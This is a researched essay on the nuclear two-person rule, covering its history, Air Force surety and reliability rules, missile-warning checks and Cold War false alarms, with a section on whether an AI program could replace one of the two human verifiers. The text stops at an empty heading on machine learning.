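# The two-person rule in nuclear command, and whether a machine could be one of the two

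## What the two-person rule is and where it sits in the chain of command

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present for, or consent to, any act that could lead to the unauthorised or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. American forces adopted it at the end of the 1950s as the "two-man rule", and US regulations now call it the two-person concept. Other nuclear powers have published much less about their arrangements.

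Two officers staff an underground control centre for intercontinental missiles. When they receive an emergency action message, the short coded message that carries a nuclear order to the forces, both check that it is genuine. Even if they agree that it is, they cannot launch without a code from outside, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. Once they have the code, the two officers must act together to launch. A maintenance team working on a warhead must also have at least two members, even when no launch has been ordered.

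All of this goes by the name of the two-person rule, and the shared name hides how different the checks are.

For the maintenance team, the two-person rule governs access to the weapon. Two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access, so that one can watch the other. The Department of Defense also requires that both have passed a reliability screening programme and know the task, and that each can detect a wrong or unauthorised step. *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, a one-sentence definition from the US Department of Energy, the agency that builds the weapons, requires that no lone individual have unrestricted access. A no-lone zone is a marked area that nobody may occupy alone because it gives access to a weapon or a critical component.

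The two officers who receive the message authenticate it, checking that it comes from someone entitled to give the order and that nobody has altered it on the way. They don't assess whether the order is wise or lawful, so they can correctly authenticate a disastrous order. A second reader may catch a misread character, and also makes it harder for one officer to act on an order that never came.

Turning the keys requires hardly any perception. The second person contributes a separate body and a separate will. In *Two-man rule*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018) draws on Eric Schlosser's history of the Titan II, a large American missile of the Cold War. He notes that its launch switches were too far apart for one person to work both, and that the missile would not launch unless both keys turned at the same time. Either officer could therefore stop the launch by doing nothing.

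Split knowledge, a related safeguard, divides a code or lock combination so that no one person holds all of it. At the start of the 1960s, the physicist Harold Agnew showed a congressional committee an early coded lock for weapons at NATO bases, with the code divided between the two custodians. Split knowledge doesn't require the two people to watch each other, and it works even when they are in different buildings. But it protects less than having a second person watch, because it doesn't restrict what anyone does once both parts are entered.

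Each of these arrangements has a verifier, meaning the person or device whose agreement is required before the next step.

### From warning to launch

The checks on messages and keys come at the end of a longer sequence. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, sets out how an American launch under attack would run, and with the crews' part added the sequence has six stages:

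1. Warning: the US Space Force watches for missile launches with infrared satellites and ground radars.
2. Assessment: military staff combine the sensor data and judge whether an attack is under way, and the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers take that judgement to the president in an emergency conference.
3. Decision: the president chooses whether to use nuclear weapons and which option to order, and needs nobody's agreement (this is sole authority).
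4. Transmission: the president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with a personal code, and the Pentagon and Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces, pass the order down.
5. Authentication: crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers check that the order is genuine.
6. Launch: the same crews act together to release the weapons.

A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in about half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, once the mechanical steps are accounted for, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. But a president who orders first use, or who chooses to ride out an attack and answer later with submarines, could have hours or days.

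The two-person rule applies strictly at the end of this sequence, where crews authenticate and launch, but it does not apply to the decision itself. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, not only the United States, the authority to order use appears to rest with a single head of state. At the start of the sequence, a similar safeguard uses two instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes "dual phenomenology", the practice of basing an attack assessment on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. As with two officers, one source can be wrong, and a second is useful to the extent that it does not go wrong for the same reason.

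The access check is not part of the six stages. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. On this list, two officers with their hands on launch keys belong to force direction, while two technicians beside an open warhead belong to force management, which includes maintaining and moving weapons. That work goes on for decades whether or not anyone ever sends an order, so the rule mostly applies to tasks that have nothing to do with a launch.

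### The always/never dilemma

Requiring three or five people instead of two could better prevent unauthorized use, but it could also stop a proper order from being carried out. Governments need nuclear weapons to always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. In *Guarding the Guardians*, a history of civilian control of the American arsenal, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1992) named this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help one aim can harm the other.

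The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, another political scientist, describes what "always" required during the Cold War. Commanders had to be able to strike an enormous variety of targets in the Soviet Union at a moment's notice, on any day and in every conceivable circumstance. Sagan concludes that political leaders asked the military to do the impossible.

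Requiring a second person's consent helps "never" because an invalid order gets through only if both verifiers are bad or mistaken, an error that engineers call false acceptance. It makes "always" harder because a valid order now fails if either person is ill, dead, confused, out of reach or unwilling, which is false refusal. Each further verifier makes false acceptance less likely and false refusal more likely. A wrongful launch is harder to remedy than a wrongful refusal, because other crews may still carry out an order that one crew refuses, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. A defender of "always" would reply that deterrence depends on the adversary believing that the order will go through, and that a force with too many vetoes might tempt someone to test it.

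Engineers regularly argued over the trade-off between safety and reliability. William Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts one such argument from his career at Sandia, which designed the weapons' electrical systems. In the late 1950s, he and his colleagues wanted to fit a missile warhead with a switch that would prevent it from arming until the switch sensed the motion of flight. An Army project officer objected that the switch, even if it improved safety, might keep the warhead from working at the critical moment. The engineers changed the design so that the switch operated during launch, not during the part of the flight that worried him. The Army never accepted the need for such switches, but the Air Force's safety reviewers got them adopted.

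The Department of Defense sets a numerical standard for "never" in the hardware. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The human part of the system has no such figure, and the two-person rule is a product of qualitative judgement. Stevens reports that the groups that review whole weapon systems, including crews and procedures, gave up probabilistic analysis over the years and came to rely on this kind of judgement.

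### Where the rule came from

The two-person rule was less needed in the first years of nuclear weapons because the weapons were kept in pieces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left production and peacetime custody with a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, unless the president directed otherwise. Early bombs had a removable nuclear capsule, and in principle the military could not get the capsules until the president ordered the commission's chairman to release them. This was a kind of two-party check between institutions.

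It gradually weakened during the 1950s. In August 1950 some non-nuclear components went to bases in Britain, according to the commission's own paper on custody, which accompanies Sam Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. From late 1954 military personnel ran storage sites close to the forces. The design of the weapons then changed, and the first one with a sealed core went into production in January 1957. Stevens writes that from then on nobody could clearly tell a peacetime weapon from a wartime one, since the weapon always contained everything needed for a detonation.

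A board of officers reviewed the safety of the sealed designs in February and March 1957 and made 18 recommendations. Within two months the Air Force had set up a standing safety group. One of its concerns was sabotage. In January 1958 the group recorded that a knowledgeable insider could set off a missile warhead then under development, and that physical security was the main deterrent. Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, one of the group's early members, argued that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough, and that the disciplined behaviour of the people handling them had to count as part of the system. Stevens traces the "Two-Man Rule" to this thinking.

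Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, gave a different account. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, his memorandum of 15 October 1958 (Iklé, 1958), proposed locks on the weapons themselves. In a later recollection, reposted on a blog as *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he said that a lone airman might once have had access to a weapon, that his study recommended two people at all critical controls, and that General Curtis LeMay had all its recommendations carried out. The last claim seems overstated, since Congress was still pressing for locks in 1961. Both accounts are participants' recollections from decades later, and about all one can safely take from them is the period, on which they agree. The accounts are compatible, since Stevens gives Iklé some of the credit for the locks and for the screening of personnel.

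In 1959 Strategic Air Command's bombers began to carry a cockpit switch, called the War-Peace Switch by crews, that a second crew member had to use to affirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. On 10 June 1960 a Defense Department directive extended the Air Force's safety studies to all the services and called for "positive measures" against deliberate launch or release without orders from competent authority. Its stated goal was the maximum safety consistent with operational requirements, which reflects the always/never dilemma.

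Weapons in Europe remained a concern. In February 1961, Chet Holifield, chairman of an ad hoc subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), wrote to President Kennedy after members had visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries. He described the danger of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called a "fictional" system of custody. American personnel were the legal custodians of weapons that allied forces held. Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the committee had been interested in a "permissive link" since 1960, and that its report to the president had recommended electronic devices to improve custody. These became permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

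The official name changed from "two-man rule" to "two-person rule" sometime between those early studies and the 2020 handbook. Wellerstein treats the two names as synonyms, and the older one is still common.

### A machine as one of the two

Machines have therefore long been able to block an action that two people agree on, since a coded lock stays shut even if both want it open. The newer question is whether a machine could replace one of the two people, so that one officer and one program do what two officers do now.

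Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put artificial intelligence directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. He expected this to become more likely without agreements or norms against it. American policy covers the issue only in part. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. The Congressional Research Service quotes the defence act for fiscal year 2025 as stating that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. Requiring a human in the loop means that a person must act before a system can proceed. It does not specify how many people must act, so a crew of one officer and one program would seem to meet the requirement.

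A machine serving as one of the two could compare a message with a code equally well at any hour. But if every control centre ran the same program, a single fault or deception could defeat it everywhere. The same fault or deception could also get past the officer beside the machine if he had learned to accept its output instead of checking for himself, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A single failure that defeats both verifiers is a common-cause failure, and it reduces two checks to one. Human pairs are vulnerable to it too, since two officers with the same training can believe the same false message.

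Whether a machine could be one of the two may depend on the check. Matching a code is close to what computers already do. Noticing that a colleague has begun the wrong procedure on a warhead requires broader abilities, and it is far from clear what it would mean for a program to decline to turn a key.

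## Who counts as a second person, and what the pair is there to stop

Chapter 5 of the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a U.S. Air Force instruction amended in April 2022, specifies who may be the second person for everyone who works on the service's nuclear weapons. "Surety" is the Pentagon's word for the policies and controls that prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use while keeping the weapons effective.

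The instruction serves four standards that the Department of Defense sets for all the services. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), they call for measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate pre-arming, arming, launch or release, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
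3. inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in plausible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming or launch.

The reference to digital means is new. In the Department of Defense's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the senior official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department wanted them to cover digital threats because it relies more and more on digital technology as it replaces Cold War systems. The fourth standard previously required only "adequate security", and the Air Force's instruction, which predates the change, still has that wording. The new version takes effect only once the services have rewritten their own rules. The department defines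 "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

The two-person rule mainly serves the standards on deliberate use and on access, and the Air Force now claims less for it than it once did. The President and the Bomb's archive entry *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* quotes the 2013 version, which was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The current chapter aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The newer wording is probably more accurate, since a colleague two metres away may be too slow to stop a wrong act but will see it.

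### What each member must bring

A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorised. Their supervisor must verify that each of them:

- holds certification under the personnel reliability programme;
- knows the surety requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure;
- has completed surety training;
- has a designation for that particular task.

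Records are enough to confirm certification, training and designation, but knowledge and the ability to detect a wrong action are harder to establish. Under U.S. Air Force (2020) rules, an instructor trains people before they start nuclear work and again every 15 months. The training covers the two-person concept, security, hazard reporting and the weapon system's safety rules. It includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 per cent, and anyone who fails must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work. Commands certify people separately for hands-on tasks such as loading and maintenance. A pass shows that a technician knows the rules, but the supervisor still has to judge whether he would notice a colleague reaching for the wrong connector.

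Members must take immediate steps to prevent or stop an incorrect procedure or unauthorised act, and must report any deviation to a supervisor at once. Their duty continues until authorised people relieve the team or the team has secured the weapon. The chapter makes no exception for rank, so a junior technician must stop a senior one, which may be hard in practice. The U.S. Air Force's original text of March 2020 included a warning to military members that failing to observe these provisions violated Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The amended text omits that warning, but the duties remain mandatory.

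### When two people do not make a pair

Two people may both have good reason to be there and still not qualify as a team. Interim certification allows someone to work before the full reliability checks are complete. Two people with interim certification may not form a team, although one can apparently work with a fully certified colleague. A pilot with interim certification also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. Both restrictions ensure that at least one person close to the weapon has passed every check.

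An entry controller, who decides who may enter a no-lone zone, cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. The instruction gives no reason for this. Two plausible reasons are that the controller may not be able to see from the boundary what the person inside is doing, and that watching that person would distract the controller from the entrance.

Some people cannot join a pair because of what they know. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how vulnerable a weapon is to a deliberate unauthorised detonation. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to this information, however trustworthy, from a two-person team that could reach a weapon, and the military departments must keep track of these people. The rule separates the knowledge from physical access, much as split knowledge separates the halves of a code. It also prevents the people best equipped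 to recognise subtle sabotage from standing beside the weapon to watch for it. The Air Force wants a second person who knows enough to recognise a wrong act but doesn't know the weapon's weak points.

The instruction also bars personnel with assignment code "M". For details, it cites the service's regulation on unauthorised-launch studies, which suggests the same reasoning.

Foreign nationals may join a pair at allied bases that hold American weapons if their country runs an equivalent reliability programme. Visitors who lack the qualifications may enter a no-lone zone for a specific task, but only if a full pair escorts them and both escorts can recognise a wrong act. A qualified technician accompanied only by an unqualified visitor therefore counts as alone under the rule.

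### What counts as a violation

Personnel must report a violation whenever they find that someone was alone in a no-lone zone with an opportunity to damage or tamper with a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if they find no damage or sign of bad intent. The U.S. Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do the harm. A critical component is a part that could contribute to an arming, a launch or an attack on an unauthorised target if someone bypassed, activated or tampered with it.

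This definition also keeps the rule workable. A momentary breach of the zone is not a violation if nobody had time to do anything wrong. When more than two people are keeping watch, one may step out of sight, for instance into a toilet, if the place gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is and why. One member of a pair may also go out of view briefly to do a specific task if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

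A test based on opportunity makes sense because tampering may leave no trace. Someone who has altered a component has every reason to make it look untouched, so waiting for proof would mean missing the most skilful tampering. The procedures after a violation follow the same reasoning. In the European command's supplement to the instruction, the U.S. Air Force requires units to report violations through the command post to the wing commander, who must have them investigated promptly. A two-person team must then determine whether anyone performed an unauthorised act, inspect the certified components involved and re-establish the integrity of the system. Technicians must also recertify a critical component whenever two-person control has lapsed. If someone has stored a component improperly and the investigation cannot positively rule out tampering, the component loses its certification.

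The chapter allows three kinds of deviation. The safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorise one. An emergency may justify one if it immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. An exercise does not count as an emergency, and the unit must report the event. The third applies to missile launch control centres during maintenance. Once the crew has removed every critical component, one qualified person may monitor an entrance that has two combination locks, as long as nobody knows both combinations. One person is enough there because the centre no longer contains the parts that the pair protects.

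### The reliability programme

The first of the five requirements is certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. The program's purpose is to protect the nuclear deterrent from insiders, according to the Air Force manual quoted in The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable*. Screening starts with the investigation for the candidate's security clearance. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, reports that a certifying official also reviews personnel and health records, checks the candidate against the requirements of the post and conducts an interview. Candidates take drug tests, and those selected for certain command-and-control posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations about counterintelligence.

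The certifying official is normally the person's commander, says Colonel Zannis Pappas, an Air Force manager quoted in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*. After certification, supervisors, medical staff, personnel offices and peers all help monitor the person, and the standards apply both on and off duty. Members must report any change in their work or private life that could affect their performance. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires a drug test every calendar year for all certified military members. Guards may come under separate reliability rules if those rules meet the same essential standards.

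An official can refuse to certify a candidate (disqualification) or withdraw certification from someone already serving (decertification). The services must give the person due process, and they can later requalify or reinstate him. Because both members of a pair must be certified, a commander can remove someone from a two-person team without proving wrongdoing. People in the programme are also asked to report their own troubles, but anyone who fears for his career has a reason to keep quiet.

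The few public figures are old. An internal assessment, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the programme covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at bases, a little over three hours per person. The Air Force rewrote its manual to remove requirements that individual bases had added and to clarify the standards for judging fitness. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Department of Defense and the services had made recommended changes to reduce the administrative burden. The Pentagon receives annual status reports and alerts the services to bad trends in decertifications. No recent count of decertifications seems to be public, and even a full count would not show how many unreliable people the programme misses.

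The programme also assesses people individually. This can lower the chance that either member of a pair is unstable or disloyal, but it doesn't rule out both failing from the same cause.

### Where devices already replace a person

Two people cannot watch every component for decades, so the rules let devices replace them part of the time. The U.S. Air Force allows a certified critical component to be left unattended in a vault or storage container if each entrance has two locks and no one person can open both. A single lock that needs two separate combinations also qualifies. Intrusion detectors must report to a staffed post elsewhere. Another option is an approved tamper-detection indicator, a seal that shows whether someone has activated the component or reached its interior.

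These devices do part of a second person's work. Double locks and split combinations prevent one person from getting in alone, alarms register an entry, and seals preserve evidence of it. But any two people who have the combinations can open a lock, including two who mean harm. An alarm signals that something has moved, but not whether it was allowed to be there, and a broken seal doesn't show who or what broke it, or why.

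Under the European command's procedures, the response to a broken seal depends on whether two qualified people saw it break, even though the seal may look the same either way. If a two-person team sees a seal break during handling, the team treats it as an accident and replaces the seal. If someone finds the seal broken and nobody knows the cause, a pair must guard the item during an investigation, and technicians must inspect the weapons and the release equipment again.

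A seal removes the need for people to keep watch between its installation and later checks, but only a two-person team may install it or verify that it remains intact. The people who store and account for seals may not install them.

The Air Force does not accept a seal in place of a pair for components that have no decertification procedure, or for those through which an operational code passes that nobody can overwrite. This is presumably because a seal reveals tampering only afterwards. That is good enough when technicians can inspect and recertify a part, but much less useful when someone may have learned a code that nobody can replace. The Air Force still accepts a locked and alarmed vault for these components because it keeps people out.

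### Five jobs and the threats they meet

Chapter 5 mostly covers people near equipment. Its rules and the duties of the crews who handle messages and launch keys together imply five jobs for the second person, though the regulations do not list them this way. Each job addresses one threat more directly than it does the other threats.

| Job | Main threat | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a wrong act | Error | A technician begins a step out of order and a colleague stops him |
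| Check a code | Forged order | Two officers separately compare a message with the codes they hold |
| Withhold a needed action | Instability | An officer tries to launch without an order and his colleague does not turn the other key |
| Question a suspicious order | Coercion | A colleague relays an odd instruction to move a component and the second person asks who approved it |
| Bear witness | Sabotage | A would-be saboteur knows that someone will see and report what he does |

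Watching a colleague's hands can catch sabotage as well as error. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes the two only by knowledge, defining tampering as knowingly performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. The second person must stop both, so he doesn't have to work out which he is seeing. Error is easier to deal with, because a colleague who has made a mistake usually wants to hear about it, while a saboteur will choose an act that looks like ordinary work. This is why the rules require a second person who knows the task, and why a guard with no technical training would make a poor partner for a warhead technician.

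Checking a code takes the least judgement of the five. It stops a forger who lacks the right codes but not someone who has stolen them, because their message will contain the right codes.

The second person can protect the weapon by withholding an action only if the equipment requires that action. On aircraft, the Air Force calls this a nuclear consent function, a deliberate act that gives two people control over unlocking the release system and pre-arming the weapon. The second person can then stop a disturbed colleague without outarguing or overpowering him, and can defeat coercion if the coercer has reached only one of the two. But an unstable or frightened officer can block a valid order just as easily, which is the false refusal that defenders of "always" worry about.

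The duty to question an order has the weakest support in the text. Chapter 5 tells members to stop unauthorised acts, which they can hardly do without sometimes asking who authorised them. But there are limits to what people lower in the chain are supposed to question. For the purposes of safety design, the instruction treats targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt. The second person can still ask whether an order came by the proper route and fits the task. This matters because of coercion. A man whose family is under threat may pass on an order that is correct in every detail, except that he would never normally give it. A colleague who knows him may notice this even when the order passes a code check.

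Even a witness who is too late to prevent sabotage takes away the saboteur's hope of going undetected and can tell investigators which parts to inspect. This job depends more on honesty afterwards than the second person's other jobs do, though it requires the least action at the time, because a witness who would cover for a friend is of little use.

### What a good pair cannot stop

Two conspirators can satisfy every requirement in Chapter 5. Each may hold a valid certificate, know the task and be able to detect the other's wrong acts, but choose not to report them. Protection against collusion therefore has to come from outside the pair. The reliability programme reduces the chance that both members are willing to collude. The Air Force also uses split-handling, which keeps parts of the launch function in separate critical components so that neither an individual nor a two-person team has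 access to all of it. Split knowledge, as the Air Force defines it, can likewise deny the complete information to a pair as well as to one person. Missile crews need a launch code from elsewhere for much the same reason. All these measures rely on the conspiracy being small, and a larger one would require further separation.

A false warning defeats the pair in another way, because it may lead to a genuine order. If faulty sensor data convinces a president that an attack has begun and he orders a launch, the crew will correctly authenticate the order. The error occurred before the order reached them, and they have no independent way to check whether an attack has begun.

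The definitions do not cover the case of an unfit president. The Department of Defense defines deliberate unauthorised use to include a detonation that the president has not authorised, and its standard on deliberate launch makes an exception for emergency war orders. The reliability programme, which requires a technician who changes a weapon's parts to pass a drug test every year, certifies people in the department and its contractors but not the president. If a president has lost his judgement but can still identify himself, the crews will find his order valid.

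## Confirming that an attack is real

Launch crews cannot verify that the attack behind an order is real, so the checks that could stop a false warning come earlier, while the warning is on its way to the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is one of the fullest public descriptions of those checks. Much of the equipment has changed since then, but the basic sequence of checks seems to have stayed the same.

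Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and computers compare it with the heat signatures of earlier missiles. Minutes later, ground radars pick up the missile. The data go to NORAD, the American-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. In 1980 NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's reserve site in Maryland. The satellites also sent data directly to all four posts, as did the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so each of the other posts could compare NORAD's analysis of an attack from the sea with its own.

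Other things give off heat similar to a missile's, so officers at the four posts confer about anything doubtful. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts measures to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

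Under a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which later rules may have replaced, sensor crews must pick an event out of the background noise, decide whether it threatens American interests and notify the command centres (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). They can adjust the rate of false reports but can never bring it to zero. They also rate how much of the threatened area their sensors cover at that moment, so that commanders know when the lack of a detection is only weak evidence that there is no attack.

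Under the instruction's "two action release" procedure, an operator must take two separate steps, such as pressing a button twice, before a missile report goes out to regional commands. This helps prevent accidental reports. It is easy to confuse with the two-person rule, but the same person takes both steps, so it doesn't add a second person's judgement. In a crisis the site commander may reduce it to one step.

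### Two sensors compared with two people

Dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor, such as infrared and radar. Two infrared satellites watching one missile from different angles can locate it better, but they don't meet the requirement because both detect heat.

Two kinds of sensor are less likely to make the same mistake than two launch officers are. The officers read the same message, so a perfect forgery will probably fool both. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but it gives a radar no missile to track. Similarly, the moon reflects radar but has no flame for a satellite to detect.

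A sensor only supplies evidence, while an officer can stop a launch by withholding consent. If a radar detects nothing, there may be no missile, the missile may not yet be in view, or an attacker may have disabled the radar. Someone has to decide which explanation is correct. Nothing physically prevents a president from acting on one source.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. That can't describe every response to a warning. Officers have begun conferences after a single satellite detected something, and in 1980 bomber crews started their engines when no sensor had detected anything. The requirement makes more sense as a standard for the final judgement that an attack is under way.

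Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the command that determines whether an attack has begun separate from the command that responds to it, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. The 2011 instruction kept the two apart in normal conditions, with NORAD assessing attacks on North America. But Hayes notes that Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, would take over the assessment if the responsible command could not make it, so the separation could disappear just when communications were failing.

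### How long the checks can take

These checks reduce the time the president has to decide, because the United States keeps the option of launching under attack. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, describes this as firing land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they arrive. The estimates below give the time since the enemy's launch, except for the decision time, which is a duration. Several come from Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer who campaigned against this posture, or from Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group.

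| Step | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | About 1 minute | Shortly after launch | Global Zero; Hart and Goldwater |
| Crews first report their confidence | 4 minutes | Not given separately | Global Zero |
| Radars detect the missile | Several minutes later than for a submarine's missile | Within minutes | Hart and Goldwater |
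| President decides | 10 minutes at most | Probably less | Blair, in The Japan Times (2017) |
| Missile arrives | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes | Blair, in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* |

Launching a response also takes time. Blair, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, put it at two minutes for land-based missiles and 15 for submarines, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two and 12. The submarine figure matters less here, because submarines at sea don't have to fire before the attack arrives. For an attack from submarines with a 15-minute flight, subtracting four minutes for the first report and two for the launch leaves nine for radar confirmation, the emergency conference, the president's briefing and the decision. For a land-based attack with a 30-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves 24.

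The first report on a land-based attack probably rests on one kind of sensor. Global Zero says that the missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, so the missile may still be climbing four minutes after launch, and in Hart and Goldwater's sequence the radars that would confirm the attack come last. Crews can report with more confidence if they wait, but every minute they wait leaves the president less time to decide. According to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the earlier staff can characterise a threat, the more time leaders have to consult and weigh their options.

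The system can also miss an attack. Global Zero assumes that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection until they hit their targets. A rule that required two sensors to confirm an attack before any response would then prevent a response.

### Who caught the false alarms

The public record of the five best-known false alarms shows no case of one member of a pair stopping the other. People caught the errors by comparing data sources, asking whether the supposed attack made sense, or waiting. All five ended without a launch, so they can't show how often such checks would fail.

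In October 1960 a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer interpreted them as missiles. The United States had no infrared warning satellites in service, so officers could not check the alarm against a second kind of sensor. In the usual telling, they doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Retellings differ on how seriously NORAD took the warning. If the usual version is right, senior officers caught the error by using their judgement and information that radar could not provide.

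In November 1979, screens at four command posts showed nearly 1,500 incoming Soviet missiles, according to The Royal Gazette. Fighters took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's emergency command post took to the air. Six minutes after the alert began, officers at NORAD found that someone had mistakenly put a training tape of a Soviet attack into the main computer. Hart and Goldwater agree that simulated data caused the alarm, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system. Either way, the attack existed only inside a computer, so satellites and radars had nothing to detect. Several officers seem to have caught the error by tracing the data, rather than one man by intuition.

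The National Security Archive also says that the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and that he was about to telephone President Carter when he learned it was false. The November date is doubtful because accounts usually place that alarm in the late morning in Washington, and a call that woke Brzezinski would fit the following June better.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, because he had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

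Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers rejected the warning within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered routine precautions, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

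NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack reappeared. The cause was one faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that put messages into their final form. NORAD continuously sent test messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the circuit randomly turned some zeros into twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see what they were transmitting.

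This is the clearest case of a second source exposing an error, because officers could compare NORAD's message with the direct feed from the sensors. Afterwards NORAD changed the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They were less sure that officers confused by false data could have recognised a real attack that came just afterwards.

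In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it unlikely that an American attack would involve only five, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. He judged the alert false and did not report an incoming attack (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

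This is the best-known case of one person's judgement, but Petrov may not have relied on judgement alone. In later interviews he also mentioned that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, which would mean that a second sensor helped him identify the false alarm. Messmer credits him with saving the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation. That goes further than the evidence, because the officers and leaders above him might well have waited for the radars too if he had reported an attack.

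In January 1995, Russian radars tracked a large research rocket launched from Norway, and in the usual account the alarm reached President Yeltsin. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) treats accounts of the incident as uncertain. It reports that Russia's leaders could have used their satellites to reliably rule out an attack from American land-based missiles, but not one from Trident missiles on submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

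Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles would have been less reassuring here, because a single missile might open a larger attack. Slides by the physicist Theodore Postol (2022) show how a nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind a Russian warning radar. The second sensor helped with only part of the question. The rest probably became clear with time, as the rocket flew on without threatening Russia. The public record doesn't identify one person who caught the error.

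### What machine learning adds

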